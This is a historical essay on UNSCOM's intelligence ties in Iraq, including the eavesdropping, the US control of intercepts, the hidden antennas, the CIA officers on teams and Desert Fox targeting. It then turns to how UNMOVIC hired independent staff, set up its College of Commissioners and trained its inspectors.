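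The inspectors could record coded messages that they could not read. They sent the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, who decoded and translated them. This took so long that the results, such as a warning that inspectors were about to arrive at a factory, never helped an inspection already under way. But the recordings also contained instructions to hide banned material, which UNSCOM could use to work out how Iraq organised the concealment.

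UNSCOM also used inspections to provoke a reaction it could study. Ritter would fly into Baghdad with a large team and tell the Iraqis to be ready at eight the next morning, without telling them where he was going. Sometimes he picked a site where he knew there was nothing to find. His inspectors wrote down number plates, when vehicles passed and when somebody picked up a radio. If an official at one site picked up a phone just as someone at another answered, UNSCOM inferred that they were in contact. It then compared these notes with intelligence from all its other sources. Ritter told Frontline that UNSCOM was no longer just assessing intelligence but also collecting it, with methods normally associated with national governments.

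Few people knew the details of these inspections. Ritter reported on them to Ekéus personally and refused to file reports that colleagues could read. He kept French colleagues out in particular, because he expected them to tell Paris. He admitted that the secrecy eventually hurt UNSCOM. When Iraq blocked a team at an intelligence building, UNSCOM could not tell the Security Council exactly what it was looking for, and Iraq could say that the inspectors only wanted to provoke it. Ekéus warned Council members in early 1997 of the risk of learning about Saddam's security, but it is not clear that he told them about the scanners.

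Ekéus defended the programme when the press reported it. He told Lynch that UN inspectors had controlled it, that he had accepted American help to find weapons, and that inspectors had signed a promise not to give their data to governments. Ritter also denied that the US had run it. "Hell, no," he said. American officials' later account of 1996 and 1997 supports both men on who controlled the programme.

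The promise of confidentiality was worth much less because UNSCOM was handing the recordings to the British, Israeli and American governments. Ritter told Lynch that when his team found anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it," but doing so would not have removed it from the recordings those governments held. Ritter had been more candid in his Yale-UN interview the previous October. He said that what he learned about the Special Republican Guard reached all three governments because he worked on it with their experts, and that it was obviously valuable to them. It went only to governments that the chairman had approved.

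UNSCOM had nobody who could decode and translate the recorded messages, so Ekéus's decision to give the recordings to national agencies was defensible. But once the agencies had them, he had no control over what else they did with them.

### The American takeover

In March 1998 the United States took over the interception. American officials told Lippman and Gellman that Ekéus and Butler had feared for the inspectors' lives if Iraq discovered the portable equipment. TIME reported that the British, who had been deciphering the recordings, were also tired of thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. Ritter said instead that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to drop out because it wanted all the results for itself.

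These motives could easily have coexisted. Carrying a hidden recorder past Iraqi soldiers was dangerous, and the American solution both removed that danger and gave the United States sole control.

Officials described to TIME how the system worked. Operatives of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as part of an UNSCOM team and installed small monitors inside ordinary-looking objects. The monitors tracked only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. A relay in a nearby country sent the signals by satellite to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, where computers searched them for key words. UNSCOM's inspectors no longer handled the recordings.

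At UNSCOM, the United States allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. It excluded Ritter, who had started the programme, because of questions about his marriage to a Russian and the investigation into his dealings with Israel. UNSCOM also received only partial transcripts from the NSA, whereas Israel's codebreakers had provided complete ones.

American officials said they had passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. Lippman and Gellman point out that UNSCOM could not know whether this was true, because the United States alone controlled the flow of data. Some UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and inspect the raw material, but one visit would not have ended American control of the data.

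Ritter told Lynch that by the time he resigned in August 1998, the United States had never briefed UNSCOM on what it heard. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM. Their reply is plausible, since Ritter had no access and could not have known everything that Butler and Duelfer saw.

On 7 January 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had kept some of the intercepted material, including information that might help it to destabilise Saddam's government. Until then they had denied using intelligence from UNSCOM's work for American purposes. They now called the material a bonus and said it had been of little value in the campaign against Saddam. Officials told TIME that it could have helped to track his security team and pick bombing targets, but that the United States already had much better sources. Their estimate of its value is less reliable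 than their admission that the United States kept it, because they were trying to play down the affair.

Reports conflict on when the listening ended. TIME says the inspectors took the devices out in their baggage when they left in December 1998. Lynch's sources believed the operation was still running in January.

Butler denied more than American officials did. "We have never conducted spying for anybody," he said on 6 January (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). He had also told Lynch that it was "completely false" that he had handed over an intelligence operation to the Americans. The next day American officials said that the United States had taken control of it. Butler may have meant that he never intended to help Washington for its own sake, which the American account does not contradict. He was right that Security Council resolutions allowed UNSCOM to accept help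 from any government.

State Department spokesman James Rubin was more careful, saying that as far as he knew, the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime." This denial covers only the purpose of the collection. The United States could have gathered the information to find weapons and then used it for something else. A White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." In a loose sense that was true, because the Security Council had told UNSCOM to find what Iraq was hiding. But the Council wanted the results for itself and had not asked UNSCOM to help any member overthrow Saddam.

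The Washington Post reported that Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, had what he regarded as "convincing evidence" that UNSCOM had helped United States intelligence, in a passage quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. His spokesman rejected this the same day in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), saying that Annan had "only rumours". Annan had asked Butler, who denied the allegation. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council and not to Annan, and he had no access to the American intelligence that it received.

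William Arkin, an American military analyst, later gave a different account, quoted in emptywheel's *They've Been Lying since 1991* (2005). He wrote that Annan's office had hired him in 1998 to look into the allegations, and that UNSCOM "was being used". He also claimed, going further than any official did, that UNSCOM had set up surveillance programmes to support Saddam's overthrow. If Annan's office hired someone to investigate the rumours, it must have taken them seriously, but that does not prove that it had evidence by January, still less that Arkin was right about the programmes' purpose.

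The leaks were also part of a quarrel over Butler. Rubin blamed them on people on the 38th floor of the UN building, where Annan had his office, and American officials told TIME that Annan's staff wanted to discredit Butler and end UNSCOM. The leakers may well have had such motives, but the American officials with the most reason to deny the story eventually confirmed its main points.

### Antennas in the camera system

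The most damaging report, in the Washington Post on 2 March 1999, concerned equipment that UNSCOM had installed in 1996 to send pictures from its cameras in Iraqi factories to its Baghdad headquarters. The Post said that the American technicians who installed and ran this equipment had hidden antennas in it. John Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* says the antennas picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the technicians were intelligence operatives, and that at least two others whom the US government had lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA.

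Springer explains that this operation was worse than the one officials had already admitted, because it was unknown to UNSCOM and designed to collect information unrelated to banned weapons. The argument about shared frequencies did not justify it, since the army units whose messages it intercepted were not the bodyguards who hid documents. Ekéus had been able to decide whether the scanners were worth the risk, but nobody at UNSCOM could make that decision about the antennas.

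The Post based its story on unnamed government employees and on documents describing the classified operation. This is stronger evidence than one former inspector's recollection, but weaker than the on-the-record statements and official confirmations about the earlier eavesdropping. The White House did not deny the story. Its spokesman, David Leavy, acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge. He said that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break Iraq's concealment, and that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to pursue regime change. That denial did not cover intelligence that the United States gathered for its own use.

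Green Left's *Spies in UNSCOM* quotes the Post as reporting that spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat earlier categorical denials. Governments often refuse to discuss intelligence, so their silence does not prove the story. But it is hard to see why all four would not have denied such an embarrassing report if they knew it was false.

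Annan, Butler and Ekéus all said they had known nothing about such an operation. Their denials are consistent with the charge that the Americans had deceived UNSCOM as well as Iraq. Annan said he would have preferred everyone travelling "on the U.N.'s ticket" to concentrate on weapons. All three feared that the affair would make it harder to verify other arms control agreements.

If the Post was right, UNSCOM's dependence on loaned staff made the operation easy. Technicians from one government installed and ran the equipment, and evidently nobody else at UNSCOM examined it closely enough to find the antennas. A promise to take no instructions from home could not protect UNSCOM from a technician who had been sent to break that promise.

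### CIA officers on inspection teams

In his book *Endgame* (1999), Ritter also alleged that the CIA had become actively involved in inspections in 1992. Philip Shenon, who read the proofs before publication, reported the allegation in *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (1999). Ritter said he had planned some of UNSCOM's largest inspections with a senior CIA official he called "Moe Dobbs", whose men drove vehicles, organised supplies and ran communications. He praised them as good people to have around in a difficult situation.

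Ritter wrote that the CIA's role was biggest in June 1996, when nine of its paramilitary officers joined a team that wanted to inspect Republican Guard compounds. Iraq blocked the team for several days. That month, Iraqi dissidents tried and failed to overthrow Saddam, and some of the plotters belonged to units that UNSCOM was trying to inspect. Ritter came to suspect that the CIA had timed the inspection to help the coup, but admitted he had "no proof" of Dobbs's involvement, only "a strong set of coincidences".

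Intelligence officers are known to have served on the inspection teams. Kay acknowledged this in 1992. American officials said in January 1999 that spies had worked undercover on the teams, according to a New York Times report quoted in Norman Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*. Other countries also sent intelligence officers, including a senior KGB officer from Russia, according to TIME. What these people did for their own agencies is much less certain. American officials insisted to Lippman and Gellman that no American inspector reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels, but this is hard to reconcile with Ritter's account of private debriefings, and the camera story contradicts it outright.

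Ritter did not object to CIA officers as such. He told Frontline that an inspector's employer did not matter as long as the inspector worked for Ekéus and took orders from nobody else. UNSCOM needed people who could drive trucks or disarm bombs, and this principle was reasonable for them. But UNSCOM had no reliable way to tell whether a borrowed officer was following it.

The claim about the coup is much weaker than the rest. UNSCOM had its own reasons to inspect the Special Republican Guard, and anyone plotting against Saddam would have looked for allies among his guards. The same units would therefore have been involved in both the inspections and the plot even if the CIA had kept the two operations separate. Leavy's warning to reporters not to treat everything former employees said as "sacrosanct" was self-serving, but it was fair on this point.

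Ritter later became more certain. His 2005 book, *Iraq Confidential*, says that the CIA manipulated and sabotaged the UN's work, according to Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005). *Truth Squad*, the Village Voice's review of the book, describes American agencies using inspections as a front for covert operations, and UNSCOM turning to Britain and Israel for help because the CIA resisted. The part about Israel fits what Ritter said in 1998, when he had less reason to attack the inspections.

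His account of his own actions is reliable, and official admissions in January 1999 confirmed what he said about the eavesdropping. He was less reliable about what others were hiding. In October 1998 he told Sutterlin that Iraq still held a large portion of what it had wanted to keep, but the Iraq Survey Group later found no significant stockpile.

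## Whether the intelligence ties ended UNSCOM

UNSCOM left Iraq three weeks before the press reports of January 1999, so the reports cannot have driven it out. When it left, Iraq had been refusing most cooperation for months, and Russia and France already wanted to replace UNSCOM. The reports could affect only whether the Security Council could send UNSCOM back. But the intelligence work had gone on for years before the newspapers described it, so it may already have done harm.

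### From the 1997 expulsions to the bombing

The final confrontation began with an argument over access in the autumn of 1997, a few months after Butler took over. In June 1996 Ekéus had given Iraq rules, known as the "modalities", for inspecting places that Iraq declared sensitive. Inspectors had to wait at the gate for a senior official, and only a few could go in. Butler told Sutterlin in 2001 that Iraq let just three people inspect sites of ten square kilometres. Once, inspectors waited at the front while trucks carried documents out of the back.

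Butler warned Tariq Aziz around September 1997 that he would change the rules if Iraq kept using them this way. Aziz was furious. In October Russia abstained on a Council resolution about Iraq's failure to comply. Butler thought the abstention showed Iraq that the permanent members were no longer united. In November Iraq ordered the American inspectors out.

The inspectors soon returned, and in February 1998 Annan flew to Baghdad and settled a dispute over access to presidential sites. On 5 August Iraq suspended inspections again. The Council offered a "comprehensive review" of Iraq's compliance if Iraq resumed cooperation, but did not promise that the review would end sanctions. Iraq responded on 31 October by blocking monitoring as well, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*.

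Iraq backed down on 14 November, with American and British strikes imminent, and the inspectors went back to work four days later. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. The bombing began the next day. Within a week Iraqi officials declared that UN weapons inspectors would never return.

### Why Iraq stopped cooperating

The timing supports Findlay's view that the spying charge was an excuse. Iraq had accused inspectors of spying since 1991 but let them work for six years. It acted when something else was at stake, such as the access rules in 1997 or sanctions in 1998. But Findlay's footnote cites an interview with Butler, who was not a neutral witness.

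The best-supported explanation for the break in August 1998 is that Iraq no longer expected cooperation to end sanctions. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, described the turning point in *Interview with Sergey Lavrov* (Sutterlin 2001). By July 1998 the IAEA had only a few questions left about Iraq's nuclear programme, and they concerned its history, not missing material. Russia, France and China proposed a resolution noting that nuclear work had moved from disarmament to monitoring. It would not have lifted any sanctions, because the chemical, biological and missile questions remained open, but it would have shown Iraq that cooperation brought progress. The United States and Britain blocked it. Lavrov said Iraq then concluded that it would get nothing as long as Saddam was in power.

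Duelfer, Butler's deputy, gave Sutterlin almost the same explanation. A Russian ambassador and an American official had little reason to invent the same story, especially one that reflected badly on Washington.

Butler partly agreed. He told Sutterlin that the United States seemed to want Saddam's removal as well as his disarmament, and that it might reject a finding that Iraq had disarmed. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, had said something to that effect in public, which added to his worries. Butler asked Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the UN, for help. Richardson authorised him to assure Iraq privately, on behalf of the US cabinet, that this would not happen if Iraq complied. Butler took the assurance to Baghdad in mid-1998, but the talks collapsed and he never delivered it.

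Butler nevertheless thought it too kind to say that Iraq had "given up hope". He believed Saddam was determined to keep the ability to make banned weapons and had decided to get rid of UNSCOM. The later failure to find a stockpile weakens this account, though Iraq may still have wanted to protect its knowledge and equipment.

From 1996 Iraq also had to fear inspections of the organisations that protected Saddam. Buchanan told Krasno (2001) in a *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* that inspecting them was bound to bring UNSCOM to "a crunch point".

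Susan Wright, who wrote the article "The Hijacking of UNSCOM", puts much more weight on the spying. In remarks published by the Institute for Public Accuracy when inspectors returned in 2002, she said that Iraq exposed its defences if it cooperated with inspectors who were also spying, but that if it resisted, the United States could treat its resistance as a reason for war. This dilemma helps explain why a government with few weapons left might still obstruct inspections.

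Her argument is less useful for explaining why Iraq acted when it did. UNSCOM began intercepting communications in 1996, but Iraq did not expel the Americans until late the following year. Butler, Lavrov and Buchanan do not mention Iraq discovering the scanners in their accounts of the break. Iraq probably believed that inspectors were spying, but it had believed this since 1991, so the belief alone cannot explain a decision it made in August 1998.

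### Whether Butler's report caused the bombing

Lavrov blamed Butler for the bombing. He said inspectors made about 400 visits in the month before the report and had problems on only about five. One was at a camp run by an Iranian opposition group, where Iraqi guards controlled only the outer ring and the Iranians inside refused to let the inspectors in. Lavrov also said that in early December Butler promised the Russian prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, a positive report while telling the White House that it would be negative. By his account, Washington had the text three days before the Council did.

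Butler denied any collusion and said his report "danced to nobody's tune", according to Arms Control Today. He told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that he was in the Council when the bombing began and that it surprised him.

Washington and London ordered the attack on 13 December, two days before the report reached the Council, because they expected it to be negative. This fits Lavrov's story, but they could have guessed the report's contents without a secret copy. Butler had already told the Council of some problems in late November, and IPS reported before the bombing that he had called a standoff at the Baath Party headquarters "very serious". But his conclusion was not certain in advance. Several diplomats still expected the Council to begin its review in January, and the IAEA said it had received enough cooperation.

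Butler also complained in his report that Iraq had refused to hand over documents and had given no new information about its biological weapons or VX nerve gas. Inspectors can enter every building on a list and still learn nothing about these weapons, so the number of trouble-free visits does not prove that the report was unfair.

Ritter later went further than Lavrov, alleging in a documentary that Butler had agreed at a White House meeting to time an inspection so that the United States could bomb before Ramadan. Butler said no such meeting took place. Ritter had resigned months before the December bombing, so even if he was right about an earlier meeting, it would not show that Butler wrote the December report as instructed.

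### What the bombs hit

The attack, called Operation Desert Fox, lasted 70 hours and used about 415 cruise missiles and 650 aircraft sorties. Its stated purpose was to "degrade" Iraq's weapons programmes and "diminish" its ability to threaten its neighbours. Weiner (1999) reported in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* that Ritter's accusations soon led people to suspect the Americans had used UNSCOM's information to find their targets. The day Weiner's article appeared, the military analyst Arkin published the target list in the Washington Post, using figures from the US military.

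| Category | Targets | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including palaces and ministries | 20 | 18 |
| Security organisations linked to weapons programmes | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons research and production | 12 | 12 |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Economic: an oil distribution point near Basra | 1 | 1 |

The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Desert Fox* lists the same categories but says aircraft struck 97 targets, not 87. The higher figure may include targets that were attacked but not hit.

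Arkin counted 49 of the 100 targets as part of the regime itself, such as palaces, secret police offices and guard units, and only 13 as related to chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The US defence secretary, William Cohen, said that planners had avoided some suspected weapons plants to spare civilians. Arkin rejected this explanation, writing that the American commander, General Anthony Zinni, would bomb only sites that intelligence had identified with great certainty, and that planners did not know exactly where the chemical and biological weapons were.

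Arkin argued that the planners knew far more about Saddam's guards and had learned much of it from UNSCOM. He wrote that the folders UNSCOM compiled for inspecting particular buildings "became the basis for the targeting folders" that pilots and missile crews used. He based this on the precision of the target list and on his contacts with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. The bombs hit the barracks of individual Special Republican Guard battalions, the Special Security Organization's computer centre and the office of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, whom Ritter had identified as the head of the concealment system. Sites connected with Saddam's protection made up a fifth of the 1998 list, whereas the coalition had hit only two such sites in 1991.

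The United States probably did use information from the inspections, since military planners would have had little reason to ignore it. But Arkin named no officer who confirmed his claim about the folders, and he was not a disinterested observer if Annan's office had hired him. The United States also had other sources, including defectors and satellites. Nobody has shown that a particular target depended on UNSCOM's information, or that UNSCOM collected any of it to help the bombers.

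Iraq could see without Arkin's article that the bombs had fallen on the organisations UNSCOM had spent three years investigating. Even if satellites had identified every target, Iraqi officials would have had good reason to see the next inspection as preparation for the next air raid.

### Why the Council could not send UNSCOM back

Buchanan expected UNSCOM to return after the bombing. The threat of force had usually made Iraq back down, and President Clinton said the attack was meant to restart inspections. It took Buchanan three or four months to accept that UNSCOM would not return.

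The Council had been dividing since 1997, and the bombing deepened the split. Russia and China called the bombing illegal. On 20 December the French president, Jacques Chirac, called for "fresh organization, fresh methods". The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Quieter on Iraq as Security Council Begins Consultations* reported that France and Russia were soon leading an effort to reshape or dissolve UNSCOM. All of this happened before the Washington Post and the Boston Globe published their reports on 6 January.

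Secret intelligence had contributed to the split before then, because it made UNSCOM's conclusions hard for other governments to check. For example, Lavrov told Sutterlin that UNSCOM had a picture of what it thought was an undeclared biological bomb, but would not show it to Iraq, to protect its source. When UNSCOM finally showed the picture at a seminar in Germany, Iraq identified the weapon overnight as a chemical bomb that UNSCOM's own chemical inspectors had already accounted for. Lavrov said UNSCOM accepted that it was wrong. Weiner reports that the American listening system of March 1998 also caused tension with Russia, China and France, because only a few Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to it.

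The January reports made UNSCOM's position worse. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, Crossette (1999) wrote that diplomats thought the inspections were now less likely to survive and that Butler might not keep his post much longer. Iraq had said after the bombing that UNSCOM could return only with a new leader and structure, but in the week of the reports it ruled out all inspections.

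In January 1999 Lavrov suggested that the Washington Post's report on the spying justified Russia's distrust of Butler, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief*. His claim in 2001 that Russia had deliberately ignored the story because the bombing mattered more was therefore not quite true. Russia had wanted Butler gone before the story appeared, and the story gave it another argument for removing him.

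On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. In April the Council did not invite him when Amorim presented his panel's report on disarmament. IPS's *UN Still Divided Over Iraq* (1999) reported that most diplomats attributed his exclusion to Russian anger over his December report. He left on 30 June. A few weeks later he told Scoblic that UNSCOM was still the best tool for disarming Iraq but had lost the Council's political support. He blamed Russia and others for attacking the inspectors instead of making Iraq comply, and thought many of these critics were uneasy about American power. But he also thought the intelligence issue had done damage, saying that Iraq and its friends had used it with "dramatic success".

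UNSCOM would almost certainly not have returned to Iraq even if newspapers had not reported the spying. Iraq had refused to readmit it, and Russia could veto any attempt by the Council to force Iraq to do so. According to the Washington Institute, the plan the Council eventually adopted came from Britain and the Netherlands, so even Britain, which had joined the bombing, had given up on restoring UNSCOM. The spying reports may have influenced Britain, or it may simply have seen that neither Iraq nor Russia would accept UNSCOM.

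The Council replaced UNSCOM on 17 December 1999 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. Several members judged UNSCOM's record during the debate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). Malaysia said UNSCOM would still be working in Iraq but for Butler's "fateful report". Russia also blamed the report, and it faulted the United States and Britain for bypassing the Council. China acknowledged some achievements but called UNSCOM "infamous" and accused it of misleading the Council, taking chemical agents into Baghdad without permission and withdrawing its inspectors on its own authority. Gabon complained of a lack of cultural sensitivity. The United States blamed Iraq and its history of "cheat and retreat".

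Russia and Malaysia did not mention spying in their speeches. But the resolution required the new commission's staff to be international civil servants under Article 100, a change that Findlay attributes partly to fear of intelligence agents on inspection teams.

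## How UNMOVIC hired, vetted and trained its inspectors

The Security Council got the idea of placing all inspectors under Article 100 from the Amorim panel, which met for eleven days in February and March 1999. Its twenty members included Duelfer and others from UNSCOM, the IAEA and the UN Secretariat. The Council had asked them how to restart inspections, and they tried to keep their advice technical.

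The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999) recommended hiring people who were technically competent, impartial and committed to the Council's resolutions, preferably with some experience of inspections. The inspectorate should also draw on many countries, but not at the expense of those qualities. It would have a permanent staff and a roster of specialists who could join temporarily. All would count as international civil servants.

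The panel advised limiting staff loans and putting more people on the UN's own payroll "wherever operationally possible". It also expected people on short appointments to learn mainly on the job, much as UNSCOM's inspectors had. Some members suggested keeping a "renovated UNSCOM" instead of starting again.

### From the panel's advice to Blix's plan

Nine months later the Council started again with Resolution 1284. Paragraph 6, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, gave UNMOVIC's new executive chairman 45 days to write a plan for the organisation. Its staff had to be qualified and experienced, come from "the broadest possible geographical base" and receive good technical and cultural training. They were to be regarded as international civil servants under Article 100.

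The resolution does not mention salaries, so a missile engineer could be "regarded as" an international civil servant while a defence ministry went on paying him. UNSCOM had already told its borrowed inspectors to take no instructions from home. The new chairman could probably have kept borrowing people under the resolution if he had wanted to.

The new chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA. He took office on 1 March 2000 and on 6 April submitted UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), in which he decided that the UN would employ and pay the staff itself. The table shows how the rules developed.

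| Subject | Amorim panel, March 1999 | Resolution 1284, December 1999 | Blix's plan, April 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | More people on the UN payroll where possible | Not mentioned | The UN pays |
| Cost-free experts | Limited use | Not mentioned | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval |
| Roster | Recommended | Not mentioned | Trained specialists who receive UN contracts when called |
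| Training of short-term inspectors | Mainly on the job | Good technical and cultural training for all personnel | A full course before joining the roster |
| Former UNSCOM staff | Not discussed in detail | Not mentioned | Free to apply in open competition |

The Council approved the plan on 13 April. *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) describes the approval as relatively smooth compared with recent debates about Iraq. Russia had reservations, and Lavrov complained in a letter to Annan that the plan lacked "a significant political component" that would help avoid conflict with Iraq. His objection was about how UNMOVIC would treat Iraq, not who would pay the inspectors.

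Blix did not completely rule out staff on loan from governments. UNMOVIC later wrote that it had used a very few specialists provided by governments for its work in Iraq, such as medical and communications staff. Borrowing medical staff seems harmless, but borrowing communications staff is harder to justify because American technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera system. There is no evidence that anyone misused a similar position at UNMOVIC. But technicians who install and run radio equipment can eavesdrop more easily than most weapons inspectors, so they should have been among the first people UNMOVIC put on its own payroll.

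### The UN's wider campaign against free staff

UNMOVIC would probably have faced pressure to stop borrowing staff even if nobody had accused UNSCOM of spying. In September 1997 the General Assembly adopted *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities*, a resolution on cost-free staff, whom the UN also called "gratis personnel". According to a summary of the resolution, the UN could no longer seek such people to save money or use them in place of regular staff.

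The resolution allowed two exceptions. The UN could borrow people for a limited time if they had very specialised knowledge it lacked. It could also accept urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded task until the Assembly had decided how to fund it. In either case, the borrowed people had to follow Article 100, and the UN had to tell all member states about the vacancy.

The pressure for this came largely from the G-77, a coalition of developing countries. One delegate said that most members of the Assembly's budget committee were outraged because the Secretariat would not give them a reliable total. The European Union was more sympathetic to staff loans. A Dutch delegate told the committee on its behalf that governments generally lent people in response to the Assembly's own requests. The split is easy to understand, since a government can lend the UN an official only if it can afford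 the official's salary.

Annan set out a timetable in the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997). He counted 204 people whom the UN would have to replace or let go by the end of 1999. Of these, 130 worked in peacekeeping and 52 at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

UNSCOM's staff were not on his list. The UN classed them as "type I" gratis personnel, along with interns and some technical cooperation experts, because they served under an established arrangement. The Assembly wanted to phase out only type II. This helps explain why UNSCOM still borrowed nearly all its experts in 1998, when it had oil money and much of the UN was having to give up the practice.

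UNMOVIC could have claimed the same treatment, or relied on either of the two exceptions, since it needed rare specialists and had a new mandate. General UN policy therefore did not force Blix to hire his own staff. But the policy did make staff loans harder to defend, and the Amorim panel referred to it when recommending limits on them. So the campaign against free staff was probably a second reason for the change, along with the fear of intelligence agents.

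### The College of Commissioners

UNMOVIC's staff could not take instructions from governments, but governments still had a say in how it worked. The Council had to approve the chairman and his plan. It also created a College of Commissioners, a board of experts to advise the chairman on policy and on his reports to the Council.

The Amorim panel had considered a stronger board, which might have included representatives of Council members and been chaired by a diplomat from one of the non-permanent members. It could have heard Iraq's complaints and drawn up the rosters of experts. The Council chose a weaker board, the College. UNMOVIC's chairman had to consult the College before each quarterly report, but he presided over its meetings. Rice's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* reports that when Blix took office, he told reporters that the College was advisory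 and that he would make all final decisions.

Annan appointed sixteen commissioners on 10 March 2000. Several were serving officials, including Robert Einhorn, an American assistant secretary of state, and Paul Schulte, who ran the British defence ministry's work on proliferation and arms control. The Russian and Chinese members worked for their foreign ministries. Others were scientists, such as a German professor of environmental and animal hygiene and a former head of India's main nuclear research centre. Schulte and Ronald Cleminson, a Canadian who had been an UNSCOM commissioner, had sat on the Amorim panel.

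Jayantha Dhanapala, the UN's head of disarmament, explained how the College's members were chosen at a United Nations (2000) press briefing. He said the Secretariat had turned down some governments' candidates to keep the group balanced. It had not considered an independent Arab expert, partly because early inquiries suggested that none might be available. The College included three former UNSCOM members because they were well qualified and nobody had objected to them.

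The commissioners served as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. UNMOVIC acknowledged that some of them put forward national views anyway. It still found the College of Commissioners useful, because permanent members of the Security Council could use it to comment on inspections before a disagreement reached the Council.

The Washington Institute took a less favourable view of the new structure. Its summary of a policy forum on the two commissions says that the Council had limited UNMOVIC's independence and was now more concerned with "supervising the executive chairman" than with controlling Iraq. The criticism is fair if independence means freedom from the Council. But the Council had created UNMOVIC, and it had already seen what could happen when some Council members stopped trusting UNSCOM's chairman. An official who argues for his government's position at a College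 meeting also does much less harm than one who secretly reports to it from an inspection team.

### Finding the candidates

UNMOVIC hired its own inspectors but needed governments to help find them. On 13 March 2000, a month before the Council approved his plan, Blix wrote to every member state and to Switzerland, which had not yet joined the UN, asking for suggestions. In UNMOVIC's *First quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000), he called the response encouraging. Many people also applied on their own initiative, and Blix interviewed candidates himself.

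His plan followed Article 101 and also called for attention to gender balance. By 31 August, UNMOVIC had 42 professional staff of 20 nationalities, according to its *Second quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). Three months later, ten of its 43 professionals were women. UNMOVIC found that having women on the teams helped it inspect private homes and areas set aside for women.

Blix kept the staff small at first because Iraq had rejected resolution 1284 and he saw no point in paying a large field force that had nowhere to inspect. He planned to hire a core staff in New York immediately and the rest once Iraq cooperated. Meanwhile, UNMOVIC would train people for the roster, who would cost little until it called them up.

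| Date | Staff in New York | Roster |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2000 | 42 professionals | Not given |
| 1 December 2000 | 43 professionals | 23 |
| February 2001 | 44 professionals | More than 120 expected by late March |
| Mid-2002 | 58 professionals | 230 |
| After the 2003 war | 60 in total | 383, including 33 of the New York staff |

The December 2000 figures come from UNMOVIC's *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000), and the February 2001 figures come from its *Fourth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001). The mid-2002 figures are less certain because they come from an unsigned brief by StrategyPage, a military news site. The brief also says that only 80 people had taken UNMOVIC's training course, which cannot be right because the first three courses had 154 participants. Findlay gives the last figures in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*,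 written when the Council was about to debate whether to close UNMOVIC. The people on the roster came from more than 50 countries.

The relationship with governments had changed considerably by October 2002, when a British MP asked how many Britons worked for UNMOVIC and what qualifications they had. The minister replied that there were seven in full-time jobs "as far as we are aware" (Hansard, 2002). UNMOVIC did not have to tell the British government when it hired a Briton or what qualifications that person had. Seven years earlier, the Foreign Office had been paying Buchanan, now UNMOVIC's spokesman, to work for UNSCOM.

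Governments still had considerable influence over who applied. When inspections resumed in November 2002, governments had recommended half of the first 100 inspectors and the other half had applied directly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Include Man With Leadership Role in Sex Fetish Clubs*. Recommending an inspector gives a government much less power than paying one, because the government cannot call the inspector home or stop UNMOVIC from renewing a contract. But a government could still have recommended an agent, and the UN had few ways of finding out.

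### A month in the classroom

Unlike UNSCOM, UNMOVIC required everyone, including people hired for its headquarters, to take a course of about a month. UNMOVIC points out that few organisations train weapons inspectors, so it had to develop much of the course itself.

| Course | Dates | Participants | Nationalities | Governments that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 July to 10 August 2000 | 44 | 19 | United States |
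| Second | 7 November to 8 December 2000 | 58 | 23 | France |
| Third | 19 February to 23 March 2001 | 52 | 24 | Austria, Germany, Sweden |

The trainees began with the history of the inspections, UNMOVIC's legal powers and what Iraq had to do under the Council's resolutions. They studied Iraq's old weapons programmes and the civilian equipment that could be used in new ones. They then specialised in chemical weapons, biological weapons, missiles or the monitoring of Iraq's imports, and practised inspection techniques. The course also taught them to work safely around dangerous materials.

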